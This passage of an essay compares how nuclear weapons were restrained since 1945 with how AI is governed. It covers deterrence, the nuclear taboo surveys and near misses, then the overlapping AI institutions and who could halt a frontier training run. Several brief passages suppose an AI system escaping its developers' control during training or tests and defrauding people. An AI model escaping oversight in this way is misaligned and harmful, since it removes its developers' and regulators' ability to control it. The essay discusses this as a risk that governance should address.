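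The last explanation is that people have been lucky. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) uses the records of the American nuclear forces to show that safeguards sometimes caused accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what he took for a saboteur climbing the fence, but was probably a bear. He raised the alarm, and because the system was wired wrongly at a base in Wisconsin, pilots there ran to fighters armed with nuclear rockets. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of nuclear policy, argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that governments routinely mistake luck for control. If he is right, opened archives should keep producing cases in which safeguards failed and something unplanned prevented disaster.

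None of these accounts covers all three facts. Deterrence and fashion mainly concern the great-power peace, while the taboo concerns only non-use. Several could also be true at once, since a leader may hold back out of fear, habit and distaste without knowing which mattered most.

### Asking Americans about the taboo

If most people thought nuclear use was unthinkable, we would expect them to reject it even when it would work better than the alternatives. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this by asking Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a bomb in a Syrian laboratory, which the president could destroy with either conventional or nuclear missiles. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, just over half did. People who opposed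 nuclear use seemed to do so mainly because they feared it would set a precedent for other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That sounds more like Paul's tradition than a taboo, and it is close to the reasoning behind reciprocity.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) used a harder case, modelled on President Truman's decision in 1945. In its July 2015 survey, a representative sample of Americans read a news story about a war that Iran had started. In the story, the president could send troops to Tehran, in which case 20,000 Americans would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war. According to *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (The National Interest, 2017), 55.6 per cent preferred the bomb to the invasion if the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and 47.7 per cent did if it would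 kill 2 million.

The best-known result is that 60 per cent of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians, as Sagan told Stanford News for *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). That figure measures support for a president who has already decided to strike, but slightly fewer than half would choose the strike themselves. The difference suggests that some people would go along with a nuclear attack they did not want.

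Respondents had motives besides saving soldiers. Another group was also offered a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader in place as a spiritual figure without political power. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that 41.1 per cent chose the deal, while 40.3 per cent still preferred to kill 100,000 civilians. Preble doubts that the results apply to every war. Iran was the least-liked country in a 2013 Gallup poll, and it had struck first in the scenario.

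*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) tested the Iranian scenario again on 2,957 American adults from a paid online panel. It varied how many American troops would die if the ground war continued, from 100 to 40,000. Opponents of nuclear use became more willing to accept it as that number rose, and even 100 expected deaths produced significant support for a strike that would kill 2 million people. The researchers also found that people appalled by a strike that would kill thousands could come to support it as a lesser evil when they saw it beside one that would kill millions. In a real crisis, officials would decide which options to show a president, and in what order.

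These experiments are strong evidence against a taboo among ordinary Americans, but weaker evidence about governments. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a 2025 review essay, calls the findings impressive, if contested, but considers the research theoretically problematic. One problem is that Tannenwald's argument is mostly about officials, who have to face allies, generals and historians afterwards, and a survey cannot easily put anyone in that position. Sagan and Valentino drew the more limited conclusion that public opinion is unlikely to restrain a president who wants to use the bomb. Any taboo among officials would therefore have to work without much help from voters.

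### Whether war has declined

Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) argued that the long peace was part of a much older decline in violence. If the world has become less warlike, people could expect restraint to continue, and perhaps to extend to new weapons. Statisticians have questioned whether the figures show such a change.

A few enormous wars account for most war deaths, which makes it hard to tell whether the peace since 1945 is a real trend. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). In the curve he fitted, wars with ten times as many deaths are only three or four times as rare. He then simulated many histories in which the underlying risk of war never changed. Long quiet stretches like the one after 1945 were common, as were bursts of violence like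 the one before it. He calculated that the post-war peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied two thousand years of wars in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016) and reached a similar conclusion. After they scaled death tolls to the modern population, wars that killed more than 10 million people were on average over a century apart. Seven decades without one therefore prove very little. If such wars occurred at random, once a century on average, 44 per cent of 81-year periods would contain none.

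In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller instead divided the number of conflicts that states started by the number of opportunities they had to start one. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than most of the nineteenth century. The rate fell after 1990, but he found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow once they began. He attributed the calmer periods to international orders, which are sets of rules that leading states built and upheld, such as the one after Napoleon's defeat. His explanation fits well with Bull's, and it implies that peace lasts only while someone maintains the order.

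Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård argued in 2020 that wars between states did become less deadly after about 1965. Clauset's result does not contradict them, because his test could not have detected even a large change this soon. It is therefore still unclear whether anything changed, and the long peace does not yet prove that anarchy has become safe. Confirming the trend would take until about the middle of the next century.

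### What 81 years can show

If the chance of nuclear war had been a steady 1 per cent a year, the world would have had a 44 per cent chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one. At 3 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 8 per cent. The record therefore makes an annual risk of 3 per cent look unlikely but is compatible with 1 per cent.

How much the record should reassure someone depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose someone in 1945 thought annual risks of nuclear war of 0.1, 1 and 3 per cent were equally likely. After 81 years without a nuclear war, they should assign those risks probabilities of about 64, 31 and 6 per cent. That is a substantial shift towards the lowest risk, but it still leaves a 27 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next 81 years.

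The risk of nuclear war varies from year to year. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, those thirteen days were as dangerous as 40 to 70 ordinary years with a 1 per cent annual risk, and the average is a poor guide to the danger of the next crisis.

The clean record leaves out near misses. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine near Cuba, unaware that it had a nuclear torpedo. By one account, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, a more senior officer on board, talked him out of it. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five.

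*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a Chatham House report that Pelopidas co-wrote, lists 13 such incidents since 1962. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance that at least one would have done so was 49 per cent; at 1 per cent each, it was 12 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Optimists can answer that somebody stopped the process every time, and that armed forces fixed many of the faults afterwards. But Petrov trusted his own judgement over the system's warning, and nobody had designed the system to rely on that.

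The record is also biased because only survivors can examine it. Imagine a thousand worlds that each run a 3 per cent yearly risk of a war that would leave no one to study it. After 81 years about 85 worlds have survived, and historians in all of them find no such war in their past. They might conclude that they had been safe. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called this bias the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper, and philosophers still disagree about how much to correct for it. The bias is much smaller for limited nuclear use, since plenty of people would have survived a single bomb on Korea in 1951 and written about it. The clean record is therefore better evidence that the risk of limited nuclear use was low than that the risk of all-out war, which people fear most, was low. Similarly, a clean record with dangerous AI would be better evidence about the risk of limited harm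 than about the risk of a catastrophe that left no survivors.

### How anarchic the nuclear order was

There was anarchy between Washington and Moscow, since no one but the other could have punished either for starting a war. But there was considerable hierarchy within each alliance, because the superpower protected its allies and had some control over them. In the 1970s the United States made South Korea give up a secret nuclear weapons programme by threatening their alliance, and later did much the same to Taiwan.

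The main treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is openly unequal. It took effect in 1970 and lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. All other members give up nuclear weapons for good and accept inspections. The five are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, so each can veto any punishment of itself. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

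Inspection works because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency keep accounts of uranium and plutonium at declared sites, and they treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a weapon. Governments added export controls after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. These measures have failed several times. Iraq hid a large programme from inspectors until it lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

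States have also used force against suspected weapons programmes without the approval of any common authority. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

This history partly supports the Leviathan argument. There are nine nuclear states instead of 25 partly because two very strong powers policed the others, and because many of the others felt safe under their protection. But no single body had a monopoly of force, and the two powers wrote the treaty together despite being deadly rivals. The fact that the superpowers never used nuclear weapons against each other is a clearer example of order without a sovereign. The small number of nuclear states is better evidence for management by a few great powers, which Bull's critics complained was unfair to everyone else.

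### After New START

Part of this order lapsed in February 2026, when New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, expired. Together the two countries have about 86 per cent of the world's warheads, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it harder to restart them.

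Accounts of what replaced New START differ. The podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, citing Russian state media, reports that Moscow says it offered to keep the warhead limits for another year and never got an answer. In October the Kremlin's spokesman called the situation extremely dangerous. France had meanwhile announced that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

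On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date, and the declaration did not mention negotiations on reducing arsenals. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports Putin saying that nobody would be forced to comply. China has long refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

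The declaration repeated wording that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used in 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* points out that a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles followed two years later, and deep cuts in strategic weapons in 1991. So a pledge that looks empty can lead to arms reductions. In 1985, though, the two governments had already begun formal arms talks.

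The treaty's end might eventually help to distinguish between the explanations of the long peace. If deterrence is the main reason for the peace, losing the limits should matter little, because either side could lose hundreds of warheads and still destroy the other. If agreed rules matter more, the two countries should start to build up their arsenals and misread each other. Nine months is too short to tell. They have already lost some knowledge of each other's arsenals, since satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile.

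### How dangerous AI differs

The following table compares nuclear weapons with dangerous AI on the features that made nuclear restraint easier.

| | Nuclear weapons | Dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few states can make | Advanced chips, which few factories can make; copying a finished model needs almost nothing |
| Visibility | Plants are hard to hide, and tests shake the ground | Large data centres are visible, but what they are training is not |
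| Attribution | A missile shows where it came from | A cyberattack or a pathogen may not |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private firms, which sell access |
| Speed | Years or decades between generations of weapon | Months between generations of model |
| "Use" | One unmistakable act | Millions of people use AI every day |

Muhammad Amir's *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, accepts nuclear arms control, with its agreed red lines and crisis channels, as a model for governing AI, but denies that anyone could enforce AI limits in the same way. Amir notes that inspectors can examine the centrifuges that enrich uranium but have no comparable way to inspect an AI model. He also notes that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produced advanced chips for Huawei within a year of the United States tightening its export controls.

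Amir seems too pessimistic about chips. Nuclear export controls did not stop Pakistan either, which built its bomb with stolen centrifuge designs and parts bought abroad, but they probably delayed it by years, and delay is valuable if somebody uses the time. Chips are also physical, so inspectors could count them much as they count plutonium. The analogy fails once training is finished. Stealing a kilogram of plutonium leaves a gap in somebody's accounts and provides enough for at most part of one bomb, whereas a thief can copy a model without removing the original and then make as many more copies as he likes. Bostrom's "easy nukes" would have been frightening for much the same reason.

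Ownership matters because nuclear restraint was mostly a matter between governments. By 1946 American law gave the government a monopoly on fissile material, and no company has ever owned a nuclear weapon. A frontier AI developer has customers, investors and competitors, so it loses money when it holds back. States lost much less by not using their warheads. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also promises countries that they can give up the bomb and keep nuclear power. AI developers cannot offer quite the same bargain, because the same model may be used both to write software and to break into a power station's computers.

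The biggest problem for a taboo on AI is defining "use". Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* quotes Tannenwald as saying that the most important restraint on nuclear weapons is that people think of them as different from conventional ones. Everyone can see whether a nuclear explosion has happened, and there is no natural stopping point between one bomb and many. People have already brought AI into war, offices and schools in small steps, so a taboo on "using AI" would come far too late. A taboo on a narrower act might still be possible, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 to leave that decision to humans. Their agreement is far from a taboo, but the nuclear taboo also took years to form.

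Amir hopes that some restraints will hold without trust because each side benefits from them whatever the other does. His example is human control over lethal force, since an army whose machines escalate by themselves endangers itself first. This is true in calm conditions, but in battle the pressure to decide faster than the enemy encourages armies to give up that control. Missile submarines partly relieved a similar pressure on nuclear states by letting a president wait out a doubtful warning. Nobody has yet found an equivalent for AI systems that attack within seconds.

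### What would carry over

Nuclear deterrence can also discourage deliberate AI attacks. A government considering an AI attack on a nuclear power has to expect retaliation, much as it would if it used missiles. The threat is weaker if the victim can't tell who attacked, and it disappears if AI lets the attacker disable the victim's forces first. Deterrence doesn't work against a system that escapes its developers' control, because nobody decided to attack. Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is an attempt to apply deterrence earlier, during development, which makes detection and timing difficult.

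Gaddis's unwritten rules might carry over if the United States and China remain the only two leading AI powers. Each would have one main rival to watch and could learn what the other will not tolerate. But the Cold War superpowers learned their rules through frightening crises in Berlin and Cuba, and satellites gave both fairly good information about what weapons the other had. Information about a rival's AI is much worse and goes out of date within months.

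Mueller's explanation should carry over best to war, because it depends on people's attitudes rather than on the weapon. If developed countries no longer want to fight each other, better AI need not change that. But governments that would never start a war may still race to develop AI. The satisfied countries Mueller describes competed hard in trade and technology throughout the long peace, and with dangerous AI the competition itself can cause the catastrophe.

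Controls on materials carry over to AI for as long as the most capable systems need large numbers of scarce chips. They can limit the number of developers, as safeguards on plutonium limited the number of nuclear states, but they do much less about the spread of finished models. They would probably also be unequal, because countries without frontier developers would have to accept inspection by countries that have them. The inspected countries would want more in return than the nuclear powers offered in 1970, when they promised to disarm, which they have not yet done.

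If luck accounts for much of the nuclear record, people survived an arrangement they should not copy for AI. It also matters that they had time to develop safeguards. The hotline between Washington and Moscow was set up 18 years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect almost 25 years after the bombing, both after the Cuban missile crisis.

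## The overlapping institutions that govern AI

Governments have moved faster on AI than they did on nuclear weapons. Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Union, China and California had binding AI laws in effect, the United Nations had a scientific panel on AI, and a network of national institutes was testing new models. None of these governments or organizations has authority over the rest.

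In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the idea. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, observed that the search for a single institution had faded within a year. They expected many overlapping institutions instead, and thought this would suit AI better. If these institutions could stop dangerous AI, premise 5 of the Leviathan argument would be false.

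### What a regime complex is

In international relations, a regime is a set of rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow on a subject. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) defined a regime complex as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". Its example was the ownership of plant genes. For centuries anyone could take home a cutting and breed from it. Once biotechnology made genes valuable, companies wanted patents on the plants they had improved, and countries with rich forests wanted payment for the raw material. Governments dealt with these claims in at least five forums, including the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules protect patents, and the Convention on Biological Diversity, which promotes sharing the profits. No rule settled which agreement prevailed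 when two conflicted.

Raustiala and Victor expected that in such arrangements, older agreements would limit what negotiators could put into newer ones, and each government would take issues to the forum that favoured it. Because nobody could make all the rules fit together in advance, they expected diplomats to write broad rules and governments to work out what those rules meant by applying them.

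*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2011) describes climate governance as a loosely coupled set of specific regimes. This arrangement falls between a single system with a hierarchy of rules and separate institutions with hardly any links between them.

A set of overlapping institutions counts as polycentric only if the institutions adjust to one another. Otherwise it is merely fragmented, and one institution can undo another's work for years. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. The treaty was therefore promoting gases that climate negotiators were trying to reduce. The protocol did adjust, but it took almost three decades for its members to agree, in 2016, to phase the gases down.

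Keohane and Victor's 2010 draft of their article gave six criteria for judging a regime complex:

- Coherence: the parts support one another, or at least do not conflict.
- Accountability: somebody can hold the actors to a standard and penalize them if they fall short.
- Effectiveness: the rules suit the problem, and most actors comply.
- Determinacy: people can tell what the rules require and plan long investments around them.
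- Sustainability: only a large shock would overturn the arrangement.
- Epistemic quality: the rules fit the science, and their managers answer for them and can revise them.

They gave the climate complex of 1997 to 2008 low marks on all six.

### The institutions in December 2026

The table lists the main parts of the AI complex by function. Its last column gives the strongest thing each can do to a developer or a state.

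| Function | Institution | Start | Legal force and strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | International AI Safety Report | First edition January 2025 | None; it advises governments |
| Scientific assessment | UN scientific panel on AI | August 2025 | None; it covers non-military AI only |
| Discussion | AI summits | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declarations that bind nobody |
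| Discussion | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | August 2025 | None |
| Standards | OECD AI Principles | 2019 | Voluntary |
| Testing | Network of national AI institutes | November 2024 | None; members mostly test models by agreement with developers |
| Binding rules | EU AI Act | August 2024, in stages | Fines, and removal of a model from the EU market |
| Binding rules | Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024 | Binds states that ratify it, after the first five; no fines |
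| Binding rules | California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | January 2026 | Fines of up to 1 million dollars per violation |
| Binding rules | New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Fines |
| Binding rules | China's measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Orders to correct or suspend a service |

The table has no row for enforcement because no international body enforces rules on AI. The EU, the American states and China each enforce their own rules on firms that do business with their residents.

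The EU AI Act reaches furthest. Its bans on a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, took effect in February 2025. Duties for the makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed most duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. National authorities share enforcement, and a European AI Board brings their representatives together. Decker's *Artificial intelligence governance in the European Union* treats the board as a polycentric system within the EU's larger structure, and argues that it could make regulation more responsive. The EU also has a common court that can settle disputes about what the Act means, an advantage that global institutions lack.

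American rules conflict more openly. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found no federal law that applied to systems such as language models, and states have passed their own laws. Colorado's law addressed discrimination by AI systems. California's requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

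China's rules are binding too, but Klein and Patrick think their main purpose is control over information. They also found that Chinese officials had already relaxed some rules and their enforcement because they feared holding back industry.

By Keohane and Victor's criteria, this complex does best on epistemic quality. The International AI Safety Report, written by researchers from many countries, gives governments a common account of the evidence. The complex does badly on determinacy, because a developer planning a data centre for 2028 cannot know which American state laws will survive or whether Europe will postpone its deadlines again. Its effectiveness depends on what these institutions can make developers do.

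### How overlap can restrain developers

A large market's rules can spread beyond its borders, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. A firm that wants European customers has to meet European rules, and it will meet them everywhere if that costs less than making a separate version for Europe. Frontier models fit this pattern because training is so expensive that a developer does it once and sells the same model around the world. A safety test run to meet EU rules therefore also covers the model sold in other countries, such as Brazil.

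OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused. The mechanism is weaker when a model is released, because the developer can choose not to offer it in Europe. Meta announced in 2024 that it would withhold a model from the EU, citing uncertain regulation. That decision protected Europeans from whatever risks the model carried but did not make it safer for people elsewhere.

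If several national institutes agree on how to measure whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, a developer cannot dismiss a bad result as the product of one country's odd method, and governments without laboratories can use the result too. The institutes have run joint exercises to compare their methods, though China does not belong to their network.

Private standards can also build on public ones. *Order out of Chaos*, a study of rules for measuring and trading carbon emissions, mapped how private standards cite others and found that most of the network centered on public rules. Private bodies preferred to build on rules that people already accepted, though governments had not planned this. Something similar may be happening in AI. Turbov (2026) points out in *Beyond the AI arms race* that the OECD's AI principles were not binding on anyone in 2019, yet by 2024 the G20 had endorsed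 them and national strategies referred to them.

Independent lawmakers can try different rules and copy what works. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill than California's, and the state then amended it to follow California's law more closely. The change gave developers more uniform duties, but it also meant that no one could learn from trying the stricter version.

Overlap also allows another regulator to act when the obvious one cannot. In March 2023, before the EU had an AI law, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT over its handling of personal information. OpenAI took the service offline in Italy for about four weeks and made changes before the authority let it return. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real women, and British and European regulators opened investigations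 under laws on online content. xAI soon restricted the image feature. These regulators acted within weeks of public complaints, and none needed permission from the others.

An institution built for another purpose can matter more than the main one. Keohane and Victor cite studies which found that the Montreal Protocol cut warming gases much more than the Kyoto Protocol did, though Kyoto was designed to cut them. American export controls on chips may similarly matter more for governing AI than institutions built for that purpose.

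Suppose three bodies each examine a dangerous model, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing the danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7 per cent. If they all rely on the same flawed test, or on the same information from the developer, the chance stays near 30 per cent, and the second and third bodies add almost nothing as backups.

### How overlap lets danger through

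That calculation assumes that any one of the three bodies can stop the model. If the developer instead needs approval from only one of them and can try each in turn, the model gets through whenever at least one body misses the danger. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, so the same three bodies, with the same skill, are a much weaker barrier under this rule.

For ordinary products, the AI complex is somewhere between these cases, because each market controls which products can be sold there. If Europe bars a firm's product, the firm loses European sales, and a faulty hiring tool sold only in Texas doesn't harm Europeans. Restricting sales in one market is much less useful against a system that could escape control or help start a pandemic. A developer that can train and run such a system anywhere can in effect choose the most permissive forum.

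Forum shopping, or choosing the most favourable forum, is an old practice. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes how rich countries moved rules on intellectual property away from the UN's trade and development body, where poorer countries had more influence, to a specialized UN agency and later to the WTO. Powerful states are best placed to do this, but changing forums can also rescue a proposal. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. After the United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, its supporters took the negotiations to the OECD.

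Patrick (2021) argues in *New Multilateralism* that informal coalitions are fast and flexible, but also encourage forum shopping, weaken established organizations and reduce accountability. The AI summits illustrate both the speed and the weak accountability. A host can put a new danger on the agenda within months, but the next host can drop it, and nobody is required to check whether countries kept their earlier promises.

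Overlapping institutions can all leave out the same thing, such as military AI. The EU AI Act exempts systems that a state uses only for military purposes, the Council of Europe convention excludes national defence, and the UN panel deals only with the non-military domain. A race between armed forces could produce dangerous AI that none of the three covers. Adding another institution with the same exemption would not close this gap.

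Meanwhile, these institutions duplicate one another's work on easier subjects. Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI, and report that firms are unsure which to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. A company with a large legal department can manage this, but a small company or campaign group that cannot afford to attend every meeting may have to stay away. Poor countries have the same problem, even where they have a formal right to speak.

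Decentralized governance can also be slow. Even the EU, which has fewer states to coordinate than a global agreement would and has common courts and a parliament, took more than three years to pass the AI Act and then postponed much of it. Frontier developers, meanwhile, release new models every few months.

### One institution or many

Klein and Patrick give three reasons for preferring a regime complex. First, governments have to understand the science, share the benefits and regulate military uses at the same time, and different bodies can specialize in these tasks. Second, membership can vary by subject, with all countries included on some and only a few capable countries on others. Third, governments can start with declarations and shared norms while they cannot yet agree on treaties. Klein and Patrick concede that nobody would coordinate the whole system, and that rivals such as the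 United States and China might set up bodies to undermine each other's. They recommend early agreement on principles and wide participation where possible, but both require cooperation, which is scarce between rivals.

Turbov is more optimistic. He and his colleagues studied 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the G20. They found that the bodies had converged on similar priorities, such as accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers, rather than dividing along the lines of American and Chinese rivalry as they had expected. The methods still differ. On transparency, Asia-Pacific economies rely on officials who authorize a system before use, while South-East Asian countries want firms to tell people when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov calls these methods functionally equivalent because both let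 someone examine and contest the result. Since nobody negotiated this convergence, he thinks it will outlast quarrels between governments, with other routes to cooperation staying open if one closes.

Turbov's documents show what governments say they want, but they are weaker evidence of what governments would make a powerful developer give up. Functional equivalence works better for transparency than for catastrophic risk. An authorization and a notice may both help a person who has been denied a loan, but a notice cannot substitute for keeping a dangerous system from escaping. Turbov also argues that scattered threats, such as criminals who run capable models on home computers, call for a scattered response. That is reasonable for detecting crime, but it does not follow that scattered bodies can stop a few very large projects in two rival countries.

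Cihon and colleagues compared centralized and fragmented designs before most of these institutions existed, and found neither clearly better. One advantage of a central body is its greater power over states and other organizations. Environmental negotiators, for example, avoid conflicting with WTO rules. Another advantage is that attending one body's meetings is cheaper than attending dozens of separate ones.

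But central bodies are slow to build and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent, while in the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to cut them by 38 per cent. A central body also has to choose between broad membership and strict rules, since countries that dislike strict rules stay out. Lobbyists can concentrate on that one body, and if it fails, everything it oversees fails too. Centralisation could reduce or worsen forum shopping and coordination problems, and much depends on how well governments design the institution. Cihon and colleagues warned that locking in a bad central body could be worse than fragmentation.

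Keohane and Victor add that an actual regime complex should be compared with a central body that governments could really create, not an ideal one. They give two examples of problems under the Kyoto Protocol. Kazakhstan spent more than ten years asking to join the group of countries with emission limits, but the rules kept it out. Studies also suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits from Kyoto's main scheme for poorer countries did not represent real cuts in emissions. A single AI agency could be just as hard to fix, and people would find it harder to turn to another institution.

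In 2020 Cihon and colleagues proposed watching whether the institutions conflict, coordinate, or fill gaps on their own. Six years later, the US federal government and several states are in open conflict over state laws, while the national institutes coordinate their testing. Europe, California and New York have partly filled one gap by writing rules for frontier models, which almost no law covered in 2020. Military AI remains outside most of the binding rules.

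Fragmentation therefore looks better than it did in 2020 for problems where separate efforts add up, such as fraud or discrimination. For catastrophic risk, a central body might be created too late, but the existing complex of institutions may include none with the authority to act.

### Licensed private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different many-centred order within one country. He doubts that government agencies can keep up with AI and sees no present path to global governance. He also objects to relying on lawsuits over misuse. Suppose someone found a spring whose water gave apes human intelligence, and sold it to them. Ball doubts that the seller should have to pay for everything anyone later did with that intelligence.

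Under his plan, a legislature would set up a commission to license several private regulators. Each regulator would write its own safety and security standards, and a developer could choose a regulator and apply for its certificate. The regulator would audit the developer every year. In return, a certified developer could not be sued for harm that users caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable if, for example, a model escaped from its test environment and defrauded people.

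Competition among regulators could produce better tests, but it could also draw developers to the most lenient one. As a safeguard, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of a regulator that ignores violations, and all its clients would lose their protection at once. A careful firm therefore has reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients.

How well this works depends on the stakes. If the protection is worth 1 billion dollars to a firm and a lax regulator has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing its licence, the firm's expected loss is 10 million dollars a year. The firm would still choose the lax regulator if that saved it more than 10 million dollars a year. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would expose half the industry to lawsuits.

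Ball's proposed regulators would answer to a public commission that could shut them down, which is one improvement on the developers' voluntary arrangements with outside evaluators. He also wants the regulators to oversee whole companies, including models that a developer uses only internally.

Ball's proposal has two weaknesses for catastrophic risk. First, developers can choose not to join, and the most reckless have the least reason to. Second, revocation comes after a regulator has behaved badly, perhaps only once a disaster has exposed it. Ball aims for "a modicum of order" rather than complete control, and argues that private bodies could later work across borders more easily than governments do.

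### Who can stop a training run

An AI system could cause a catastrophe before anyone sells it, for instance by escaping during training or internal tests. To prevent this, the overlapping institutions would need someone who could stop the work in time.

The scientific panels, the summits and the standards bodies have no such power. The national institutes can warn a government about a model, but developers mostly decide whether the institutes see it. California and New York can fine a developer that hides its safety plans or fails to report an incident, but a fine of $1 million is small compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and would have let the state's attorney general ask a court to intervene.

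The European Commission has the strongest powers written specifically for frontier models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass this threshold, which can be before training ends. The Commission can demand information, test the model, require safety measures and order it off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide sales, which would be 1.5 billion euros for a company with sales of 50 billion.

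These powers are a serious threat to a company that wants European customers. But the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and the Commission cannot switch off a data centre in Texas. A developer could comply by keeping its most dangerous system out of Europe and using it at home.

China's measures on generative AI likewise exclude models that a developer does not offer to the public, though the Chinese government could surely stop a domestic company by other means. In the United States, an executive order from President Biden required developers to report very large training runs until President Trump revoked it. Congress has not passed a law setting out when the federal government may halt such a run. The government might get a court order or use emergency powers, but it would have to improvise, possibly within days.

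Export controls can deny a foreign developer the chips it needs for a training run, and Ball thinks American controls have slowed China's progress. They do nothing to stop a dangerous project inside the United States.

The UN Security Council could in principle give the order, since its measures can bind every member state, but the United States and China, where the leading developers are, could each veto it.

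The public record contains no clear case of any of these bodies ordering a frontier developer to stop a training run. Regulators' orders, such as those against ChatGPT in Italy and Grok in Indonesia, concerned services already on offer and visible harms. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pause some of their work in 2026. Perhaps no run so far has been dangerous enough to justify an order. If one were, the government that controls the territory where the data centre stands would have to give the order.

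## Reaching firms and individuals through states

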